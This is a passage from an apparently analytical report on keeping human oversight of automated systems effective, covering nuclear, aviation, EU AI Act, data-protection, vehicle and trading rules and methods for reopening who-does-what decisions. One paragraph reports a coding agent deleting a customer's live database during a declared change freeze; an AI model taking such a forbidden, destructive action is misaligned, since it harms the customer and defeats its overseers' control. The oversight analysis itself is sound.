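The binding rules apply to individual operators. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours, or roughly a ninth of full-time work. Someone who falls short may return only after at least 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed operator, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. The plant must also certify that the person's qualifications are current.

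A minimum number of shifts ensures that an operator has recent experience, but not necessarily recent practice. The operator has to work in a position that requires a licence, but seven shifts spent watching an automated plant run normally can meet the minimum. To deal with this, the rules also require each operator to complete a requalification programme at least every two years, pass a written examination and pass an annual operating test.

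The standard programme also lists control tasks that operators must carry out, using a simulator for any that do not arise at the plant. They practise some every year, such as shutting the plant down and responding to a loss of coolant. They practise others every two years, including responding to a failure of a nuclear instrument and a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators therefore practise for times when automation fails. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own systematic analysis of training needs, if the NRC approves.

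An annual test may not reflect routine work, but the standard programme also has supervisors or training staff systematically observe operators, including how they act in real emergencies and abnormal events. Operators whose evaluations clearly show a need go into accelerated retraining. After a failed test, the NRC may require extra training and proof that the operator completed it before returning to licensed duties.

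The plant runs most of the tests itself and keeps the answers and results until the operator renews their six-year licence. The NRC can ask for copies of the tests or set its own. When deciding on a renewal, it considers whether the operator has passed the tests, whether their past performance has been satisfactory, and whether the plant still needs the operator.

### Newer reactors and changing rules

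The NRC has not replaced the 2012 guidance, and its website still carried that version in June 2026. But it has written Part 53, a new set of licensing rules intended for advanced reactors. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section of Part 53, requires applicants to describe how they assign each safety function to people, automation or the physical design of the plant. Plants must also learn from operating experience, and the NRC must approve their programmes for training operators, examining them and maintaining their proficiency. The section does not mention human performance monitoring by name, so whether plants do it may depend on whether they treat operators' performance as operating experience.

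Part 53 distinguishes plants that may need operators to act in an emergency from plants that can reach a safe state without them. It requires both kinds to have a proficiency programme and operators who can start a reactor shutdown at once from wherever they work. Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors specialists at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026) that the NRC will adjust the depth of its reviews to the safety significance and novelty of each design. They expect operators of advanced reactors to perform few manual actions in normal running and warn that this makes skills harder to keep, so they consider regular training and realistic simulation essential. They also expect some vendors to run training centrally for several plants, which could weaken an individual plant's own knowledge.

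The rules for existing operators may change too. Slides from NRC (2026) list a revision of the operator licensing regulations, with a proposal due that April, and a later NRC list gives a date in June. The minimum of seven shifts was still in force on 6 August 2026. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) timetable shows a final rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting due on 29 December.

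In March 2026, Nuclear News reported that the NRC had approved a leaner inspection programme, more focused on risk. This could direct inspectors to the plants that need them most. But the 2012 guidance relies on routine inspections instead of submitted results, so if there are fewer inspections, nobody outside the plant might notice a slow decline in its operators' performance.

### Airline pilots: landings are easier to count than flying

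Section 121.439 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the previous 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who doesn't meet this requirement must make three takeoffs and three landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Under the standard rules, captains also take a proficiency check every year, and a pilot who fails may not fly for the airline until they pass.

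The 90-day rule is easy to enforce because airlines can count landings. But it sets no minimum for flying by hand during the rest of the flight or for navigating without the flight management computer. Judging by the Boeing 747 pilots, the rule protects a skill that lasts fairly well and does little for the skills that fade.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraging them to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in handling errors during manual flight. Airlines were not required to follow the advice.

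Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general published an audit called *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). The FAA had identified a problem and recommended more practice, but the auditors found that it could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Airlines already had much of this information, because flight data recorders log whether the autopilot is on. The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to develop, keep and demonstrate manual flying skills, and guidance on measuring how well pilots monitor the automation.

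Some manual practice has since become compulsory. A 2013 FAA rule, which took full effect in March 2019, requires airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand and to handle a loss of reliable airspeed readings. The airspeed exercise covers the failure that almost all of the 747 pilots had trouble with. It guarantees some practice at a known emergency, but the FAA cannot learn from it how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

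### The EU's AI Act: what applies in December 2026

The AI Act has the broadest rules on human oversight of AI, but most of them do not yet apply. They cover high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is AI for listed uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. An AI agent that writes software for a company would usually belong to neither group, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

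The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and users take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI | Applies |
| Article 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
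| Article 26 | Organisations that use the system assign competent overseers and monitor its operation | Postponed to the same dates |
| Article 72 | Providers monitor the system's performance throughout its life | Formally applies, but probably has little effect yet |

The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the postponement does not name Article 72, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 72's monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start later. The monitoring is also supposed to show continued compliance with requirements that are not yet in force. Official guidance on the monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027.

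The European Commission's *Article 14* comes close to the report's five factors. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe stop, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement is probably the weakest, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) also criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen but does not control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer.

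The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisation must also monitor the system's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when people use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

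None of these articles requires anyone to retest the reviewers. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect data on how the AI system performs, but reviewers' catch rates are not on its list. A lawyer could still argue that Article 26 implies a duty to test, because it requires reviewers to have the necessary competence, and a reviewer who has lost that competence no longer meets the requirement, even if they were certified at the start. Article 14 likewise requires that people can oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. If authorities and courts accept this reading, an employer with no recent evidence about its reviewers would struggle to show that it complies. Until they do, an employer may reasonably suppose that one training course is enough.

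Systems already on the market may stay exempt for much longer, because the duties will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant starting date. New units of an unchanged model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and leave its design unchanged for years. If its reviewers stopped checking the results, that would not legally count as a design change.

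Article 4, the one provision that clearly applies now, became weaker in July 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff, but now they only have to take measures to support it. They are expressly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Data protection: when a human review counts

Data-protection law already applies to many of the same decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank that refuses a loan this way needs a specific legal ground and usually has to offer the applicant a human review. Banks could avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each automated refusal, so regulators have had to decide what counts as human involvement.

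Under the European data-protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, as part of their assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

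Under the UK Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it.

The legal status of a bank's loan decisions can therefore change if its reviewers stop exercising judgement, even when its software and procedures stay the same. Hsu and colleagues reclassify an AI agent on the same grounds in their proposal for banks. Agreement rates alone can't show whether reviewers have stopped exercising judgement, so a bank defending its process would need better evidence, such as results from tests with planted errors or judgements that reviewers record before seeing the machine's answer. The law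 doesn't specify either, and regulators will often investigate only after someone complains.

### Automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 covers cars with level 3 automated lane keeping, which lets the driver stop watching the road but requires them to take over on request. The car must continuously monitor whether the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely.

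The manufacturer also has to monitor the system after sale. It must have a process for following safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, closing safety gaps and updating the vehicles. It reports critical incidents to the approval authority. These arrangements can detect a driver who has fallen asleep or a fault that appears in many cars. They do not measure whether drivers who have let the car drive for years can still handle an emergency themselves.

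Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires the government to arrange to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and assess them against a statement of safety principles. The government must design those principles to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It has planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Algorithmic trading

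Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms in the EU to review their trading algorithms every year, along with the arrangements for approving and controlling them and the plans for keeping the business running if the algorithms fail. The review includes a stress test, and the firm's risk managers write a report that internal auditors check and senior management approves. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and staff must monitor the algorithms during trading hours, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.

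Unlike the AI Act, the same regulation requires firms to define the skills their algorithmic-trading staff need, keep those skills up to date and evaluate them regularly. It does not prescribe a test or a pass mark, so a firm could presumably meet this duty with an annual appraisal. Still, the duty addresses the risk that staff who were competent when hired may not stay so.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to review their risk controls at least once a year, and their chief executives to certify them. The Commission first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after faulty software flooded the market with orders. Before trading opened that day, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not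 designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The Commission fined the firm $12 million and also found its annual review inadequate. An annual review could have revealed that staff weren't reading the emails, but only if it had covered what staff did as well as the software.

### Taking permission away

Regulators have occasionally closed a plant because of its operators' conduct. On 31 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty in the control room. No reactor there restarted until 1989. The operators held valid licences, so passing the licensing tests had not ensured that they would stay attentive at work.

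Nuclear and aviation regulators can also keep an individual operator or pilot from work until that person retrains, while the plant or airline continues with others. Acting on a bad result therefore causes fairly little disruption, provided that enough qualified people remain. If most of the staff have lost the same skill, removing them one at a time will not be enough.

The AI Act's remedy is to suspend or withdraw the automated system. That makes sense if the software is dangerous, but the work may then fall to people who have not done it unaided for years. For instance, Articles 14, 26 and 72 do not require a hospital to keep a reserve of doctors who can read scans without its diagnostic software. A regulator might hesitate to suspend or withdraw that software, because doing so could harm more patients than leaving it on.

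Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, or take the more limited step of varying it. If drivers turned out to be slow to take over on country roads, for example, the government could restrict the automated system to motorways.

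## Reopening the decision about who does what

Regulators can suspend or restrict a system, but the organisation that uses it will usually see the first signs of trouble and have to reopen the decision about who does what. This is easier if it has settled in advance what would make it reconsider. The first steps are to record the assumptions behind the decision and set the triggers for reviewing it. When a trigger is met, the next steps are to find out what has changed, protect the people affected in the meantime, choose a new arrangement and test it.

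### Recording the assumptions

Accidents often happen after the assumptions behind a safe design gradually stop being true. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) therefore recommends monitoring those assumptions directly instead of collecting general safety statistics. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the shuttle programme just before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss. In Leveson's scheme, each indicator is tied to a particular assumption, and the organisation writes down how and when it will check the assumption, what it will do if the assumption has failed, and who is responsible. Adding a threshold makes a bad result harder to explain away.

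A hospital that made the Swedish mammography arrangement permanent could record its five assumptions as follows. The thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | First response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists can still read without the score | Share of cancers found in old scans, read without AI every six months | 5 points below the starting result | Read without AI for part of each week | Head of training |
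| They search low-score scans with care | Share of known cancers found in test scans that carry a low score | 10 points below the share found with no score | Hide low scores until after a first reading | Screening quality lead |
| They have enough time | Median time per scan | Under 60 seconds for a week | Cap the number of scans per session | Chief radiologist |
| A score keeps its meaning | Scores that each new software version gives to stored scans with known results | More than 2% of known cancers drop below a score of 8 | Keep the old version | Medical physicist |
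| They are free to dismiss a high score | Confidential survey every quarter | Any report of pressure to recall | Withdraw the instruction and review recent recalls | Patient safety officer |

Leveson calls steps that keep an assumption true "shaping actions" and steps that prepare for its failure "hedging actions". Regular reading without AI is a shaping action because it maintains readers' skill. A standing plan to bring back double reading is a hedging action.

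A design assumption can be wrong for years if nobody is responsible for checking it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Both the ground controller and an on-board collision-avoidance system can tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and the designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow the on-board system if the two disagreed. According to Leveson, the airline involved had not trained its pilots this way for a long time. Apparently, either nobody was assigned to check the training or whoever was assigned was not doing it.

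Thresholds need protection because the people they inconvenience may weaken them. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the plant turned off the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's faults, but the company never made sure they were fixed. Leveson wants organisations to write their action plans before an assumption fails, because people under pressure tend to deny bad news.

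Leveson would include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating how likely that is, since such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing estimated one battery failure per 10 million flight hours for its 787, but two happened in the first 52,000. This approach can produce a long list; an early version found 250 risks in NASA's safety management, though NASA could deal with most of them without continual checks. At a drinking-water plant, researchers using a related method found 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using, and the plant adopted 14. That is decent evidence that the method finds things people overlook, but nobody has shown that it prevents accidents.

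### Deciding what reopens the question

A trigger is a date, result or event, fixed in advance, that requires the organisation to reconsider the allocation decision. Dates help the organisation catch slow changes and problems that nobody thought to measure. A result is a trigger when an indicator crosses its threshold. Events include a new software version, a change of vendor, an incident or near miss, a new kind of case, a cut in staff and a sharp rise in volume. Success should count as an event too, because after Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army never went back to check its use of the system's automatic mode.

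Triggers based on results will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose a company tests 10 indicators every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing has changed. The company has an 87% chance of at least one false trigger in a year. After several pointless reviews, managers may start to ignore the triggers, much as reviewers stop checking a machine that is usually right.

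A second test on fresh cases cuts that chance to about 10%. It also makes real problems easier to miss. If one test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to take easy precautions after the first bad result and open a full review after a second bad result or a serious incident.

The organisation does not have to redesign its procedure each time. Heydari simulated a workflow in which a small amount of human review had to cover several stages. Moving the review to wherever it was most useful, given the current abilities of the people and the AI, worked better than the best fixed schedule. A simple priority rule achieved nearly all of that gain. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that a rule can stay the same while the assignments it produces change.

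### Finding out what changed

A fall in the number of errors caught can come from the machine, the people, the work or the organisation.

| Possible change | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| The machine | Run the old and new versions on the same stored cases |
| The people | Test reviewers without the aid, in quiet conditions, on kinds of error they used to catch |
| The work | Compare current cases with those in the original validation |
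| The organisation | Compare staffing, output targets and reporting lines, and ask what happened to people who stopped the machine |

Suppose a bank's reviewers used to catch 80% of planted errors in their daily work and now catch 55%. The bank gives them a separate test with plenty of time and a good reason to try. If they catch 80% on the test, they still have the skill, and the likely cause is their workload, attention or incentives. If they catch only 55%, the skill has probably faded. If they catch 80% of the familiar kinds of error but only 55% of the kinds the latest software makes, the software has started making different kinds of error.

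Heydari treats lost effort and lost ability as separate problems that can make each other worse. As a machine improves, each check finds fewer errors, so people have less reason to check even if they still can. After enough time without checking, they may no longer be able to. More credit or clearer responsibility for checking may restore effort, but a lost skill may need practice or retraining. Heydari also cautions that tiredness or a different mix of cases can look like a loss of motivation. A bank could test whether motivation is the cause by randomly varying the reward for checking and keeping everything else the same.

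Average scores can hide differences that matter when choosing an arrangement. In one of Heydari's constructed examples, two histories of working with an AI leave people with the same unaided accuracy of 68%, but those people cover different shares of the AI's failures, so the best next arrangement differs between the two cases.

### Protecting people in the meantime

An investigation may take weeks, and the system will keep handling cases unless someone stops it. The first actions to restrict are those that nobody can undo. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor in deciding how much a machine may do alone.

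In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The data was recovered from a backup. Replit then separated test data from live data, made changes easier to undo, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Limits like these are more reliable than an instruction to the agent, and an organisation can impose many of them within a day.

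The organisation should also recheck earlier work. If reviewers did well on a test in March and badly on one in September, they may have let through errors in between that someone can still correct. Returning to the previous software version may help if the vendor still supports it and reviewers remember where it tends to fail. Even temporary measures need a quick test. In 2003, Patriot units put their launchers on standby as an extra check, and this contributed to the second shooting.

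### Comparing the options

| Option | When it fits | How soon it can help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore practice | Skill has faded, and the machine can safely carry on meanwhile | Weeks to months | The practice may not resemble the real failures |
| Reduce the load | Reviewers can find errors but lack time | Days | Higher costs or a slower service |
| Change the order of steps | Reviewers defer to the machine's answer | Days to weeks | Careless first answers |
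| Narrow the machine's permissions | A few kinds of action could do most of the harm | Hours to days | More approvals than people can handle |
| Return tasks to people | People do the work better, or will after retraining | Months | Results get worse first |
| Automate fully with other safeguards | People add nothing measurable, and independent checks work | Months | People lose a skill that is slow to rebuild |
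| Stop | Nobody can control a serious harm | Hours | People who depend on the service lose it |

An organisation may be able to keep its automated system and change only how people use it. Heydari cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did better while using an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but did worse without it than students who had never used it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance from teachers, largely prevented this loss.

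Permissions are best narrowed separately for each action. Ghanem would ask how much harm a wrong action could do, whether someone could undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the information the machine uses. A security agent might then be allowed to block a suspicious connection on its own if the block expires automatically, but need approval to probe a live system. Requiring approval for everything would again lead people to click without reading. Ghanem expects that at high volumes, auditing a sample of actions within firm limits would catch more errors than approving each one, but this hypothesis still needs testing.

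For an agent that works in long chains of steps, reducing the load can mean checking less often. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, work out how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, then $L$ steps in a row are all right with probability at least $p^L$. To keep that probability at or above a target $\tau$, the organisation can allow at most

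$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

steps between checks, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $p$ at 95% and a target of 50%, that is 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check has a 99% chance of correcting whatever has gone wrong, the risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. But if checks correct errors only half the time, the same formula gives a limit of 89%. Spacing out the checks therefore makes sense only if people are very good at the ones that remain, and Li and colleagues want organisations to measure this in the arrangement they actually use.

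### Why returning tasks fails at first

A manager who no longer trusts a machine may want to hand its work back to people straight away. If those people have lost the skill, results will get worse before they get better. Take the invented figures used earlier for skill, in which a person loses 10% a month and full practice adds 10 units. Someone who has fallen from 100 to 50 and now does all the work again would reach about 73 after six months, and would need 16 months to pass 90. (People often relearn faster than they first learned, so the real delay could be much shorter.)

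If an organisation returns work to its staff and compares them with the machine in the first month, the return will probably look like a failure. The organisation needs to set a later date for the comparison, based on how long training takes, and protect the people affected until then. It can start with easy or reversible cases, have staff answer before they see the machine's result, and keep the machine running as a check. If it has too few skilled staff to supervise the others, it may have to retrain staff before it hands over any work.

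### When a change is worth its cost

Heydari gives a rule for weighing an immediate loss against a later gain. Let $\Delta$ be the immediate difference in results between the new arrangement and the present one, $L$ the difference in future value that the choice creates, $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ the cost of switching. (This $L$ has nothing to do with the number of steps in the formula above.) The organisation should switch if

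$$\Delta + \gamma L > \kappa$$

Suppose a hospital is considering having radiologists read more scans without AI. On a common scale of value, the change makes results 3 points worse now but adds 6 points later because radiologists keep their skill. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is $-3 + 0.9 \times 6 = 2.4$. That exceeds a switching cost of 1, so the hospital should switch. If the future gain is only 4, the total is $-3 + 0.9 \times 4 = 0.6$, which is less than the switching cost, so the hospital should not switch.

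The break-even point is a future gain of about 4.4. If the hospital had already switched, and going back also cost 1, it should go back only if the future gain were below about 2.2. Between 2.2 and 4.4, it should keep whichever arrangement it has. Heydari notes that uncertain measurements can also favour keeping the current arrangement, even where someone with full information would switch. That is a reasonable argument against changing course after every disappointing quarter, but also a convenient excuse for doing nothing, so the organisation should write down what result would change its decision.

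The hard part is estimating $L$, which depends on how fast skills fade, how often the machine will fail, and what people would do when it does. The result also depends on whose interests are counted, so a company that leaves out harm to its customers could follow the rule and still reach the wrong answer.

### Choosing the right comparison

When an aid's benefit is measured against people's unaided performance, the benefit can appear to grow even as assisted performance falls. In Heydari's earlier example, assisted performance fell from 90 to 85, but unaided performance fell faster, from 80 to 70, so the aid's apparent benefit rose from 10 to 15. Heydari calls this a measurement trap, and it could lead an organisation to extend an arrangement that is weakening its staff's performance.

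A stricter comparison, between the combination and the better of people alone or the AI alone, does not solve the problem. Suppose the AI alone scores 75 throughout. At first, people alone score 80 and the combination scores 90. Later, people alone score below 75 and the combination scores 85. The combination leads by 10 points both times, so this measure would show no change, although results have fallen by 5 points. The organisation has to track the results as well as any gap.

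Reopening the decision also requires knowing how another arrangement would have turned out over the same period. Switching off the aid only shows what people can do after years of using it. Had they worked without it, they would have had different practice and might now have different skills. The best evidence comes from teams that start out alike and work under different arrangements long enough for their skills to diverge.

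### Testing the new arrangement

The original approval covers only the old division of work. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed an engineering consultant whose colleagues had given an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle strayed off course after its third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to stop it. The mistake had only minor consequences because the vehicle was in a controlled setting.

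A new test should repeat every part of the old one that the change could affect, even the parts that went well. For instance, if a bank lets software settle the easy cases to give its reviewers more time, it should check whether the reviewers still notice errors when all their remaining cases are hard.

Organisations tend to make changes after an unusually bad result, so regression to the mean can make a new arrangement look better than it is. To guard against this, they can first introduce the arrangement in randomly chosen teams and compare those teams with the rest. They should test again some months later, when the novelty has worn off, and update the record with the new assumptions.

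### If people add little, should they go?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

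When people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together did better than either by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the case for keeping human approval weakens as machines overtake people, and they have done so at many more tasks since 2023. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

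Complacency is a more general argument for removing people. People check a machine less carefully once they trust it, so the most dangerous machine is one that is good enough to earn their trust but still makes serious errors. An organisation can wait until the machine clearly outperforms skilled people and then let it work alone, as drivers do with an automatic gearbox. Or it can give the machine only the parts of the task it does almost perfectly and leave people with real work on the rest.

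Splitting the task between people and AI has had little testing. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Splitting the task also works only if the machine's part needs no watching, because people with other work to do are the most likely to neglect a machine.

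Average accuracy alone is not enough reason to remove people altogether. Suppose a hospital had the error rates from the hotel reviews, so that in 1,000 decisions the AI alone made 270 errors and the AI with a doctor made 310. Suppose also that 20 of the AI's errors were disastrous, each as bad as 10 ordinary ones, and that the doctor's involvement cut these to 5. Counting each disaster as 10 errors, the AI alone would score 450 and the pair 355, so involving the doctor would reduce the total harm despite adding errors. We can't tell from the meta-analysis how common such cases are, and its experiments did not follow people for years or test what happens when the machine fails.

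People can stop doing routine checks without giving up control. Li and colleagues argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals, even if machines do all the checking. For tasks such as checking proofs or reconciling payments, where a program can verify every result, they think human checks during operation can be reduced almost to nothing. Other judgements need information from outside the system's own records. For example, confirming that the works cited in a paper exist requires a search of the literature, which software can do. Ghanem similarly says people should decide what the system ought to do, be responsible for the outcome, and keep the ultimate power to halt it, none of which requires approving individual actions.

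The case for removing a reviewer is strongest when a comparison on the organisation's own cases shows that the reviewer adds nothing, even on rare and serious errors, and a second safeguard is in place that does not fail for the same reasons as the machine. The tests of the coding agent Claude Code came close to providing such a case for approvals of single commands. An organisation that removes reviewers should stop naming them as a safeguard or blaming them for errors. It should also keep giving some randomly chosen cases to people, because otherwise it will soon have no comparison and nobody able to take the work back.

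### Do reviews only ever extend automation?

Many people who build these systems expect human involvement to shrink. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields including telecoms, defence, banking and government. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. A consultant on underwater vehicles wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

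Delegating more to the machine over time may be sensible. Heydari points out that people who work closely with a machine early on can improve it through their corrections and learn to supervise it, which makes later delegation safer. But confidence can also grow merely because nothing has gone wrong yet, or because nobody has checked. The interviews also record what people expected, and only a follow-up could show whether organisations ever delegated less.

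These decisions may well be biased towards more automation, because the savings appear in the next budget while the loss of skill may not appear for years. By then, the people who could have done the work may have left. An organisation that sees greater autonomy as progress will also see any reduction as a failure. Two of the researchers had proposed a five-level scale of autonomy that encouraged this view. After the interviews, the team replaced it with a profile of eight dimensions, including the machine's authority, the tests behind it and the skills of the workforce, and stated that higher levels are not inherently better.

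Reviews can also lead to less automation, as when the Army began backing away from Patriot's automatic mode. Outside forces such as law affect the decision too. A defence architect told Bosch and colleagues that national law, rather than technology, kept people responsible for lethal decisions, and expected the law to change quickly in a war.

An organisation can correct for the bias by stating, in every decision to extend automation, the conditions for reversing it. It can also make each extension expire on a set date unless new evidence supports it. Managers who want to keep the extension then have to show that it works, so nobody has to prove that it has failed.

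### Who can say no

The person who decides who does what should not be the one whose budget gains from the savings. Leveson suggests that monitoring and follow-up may need to go to an independent body instead of project managers under conflicting pressures. Ghanem would give the decision to a named owner outside the team that builds or runs the models, and would record who approved each expansion of the machine's permissions.

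Restricting a machine should be easier than extending its powers. For example, a reviewer on shift could pause it at once, but only the independent owner could restart it, relax a threshold or widen its permissions. If senior management overrules the owner, it should give its reasons in writing to the board or, where there is one, the regulator. The owner also needs a budget for tests and a salary that does not depend on how much the automation saves.

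Independence can fail in practice. After the loss of Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority for technical and safety decisions, but the financial and political pressures that had contributed to the accident remained. Leveson identified a risk that engineers would start to work around the authority's reviews because they took too long. As an indicator of this risk, Leveson proposed the time the authority took to give an approval. Someone would be assigned to track it, and a significant rise would lead to a review.
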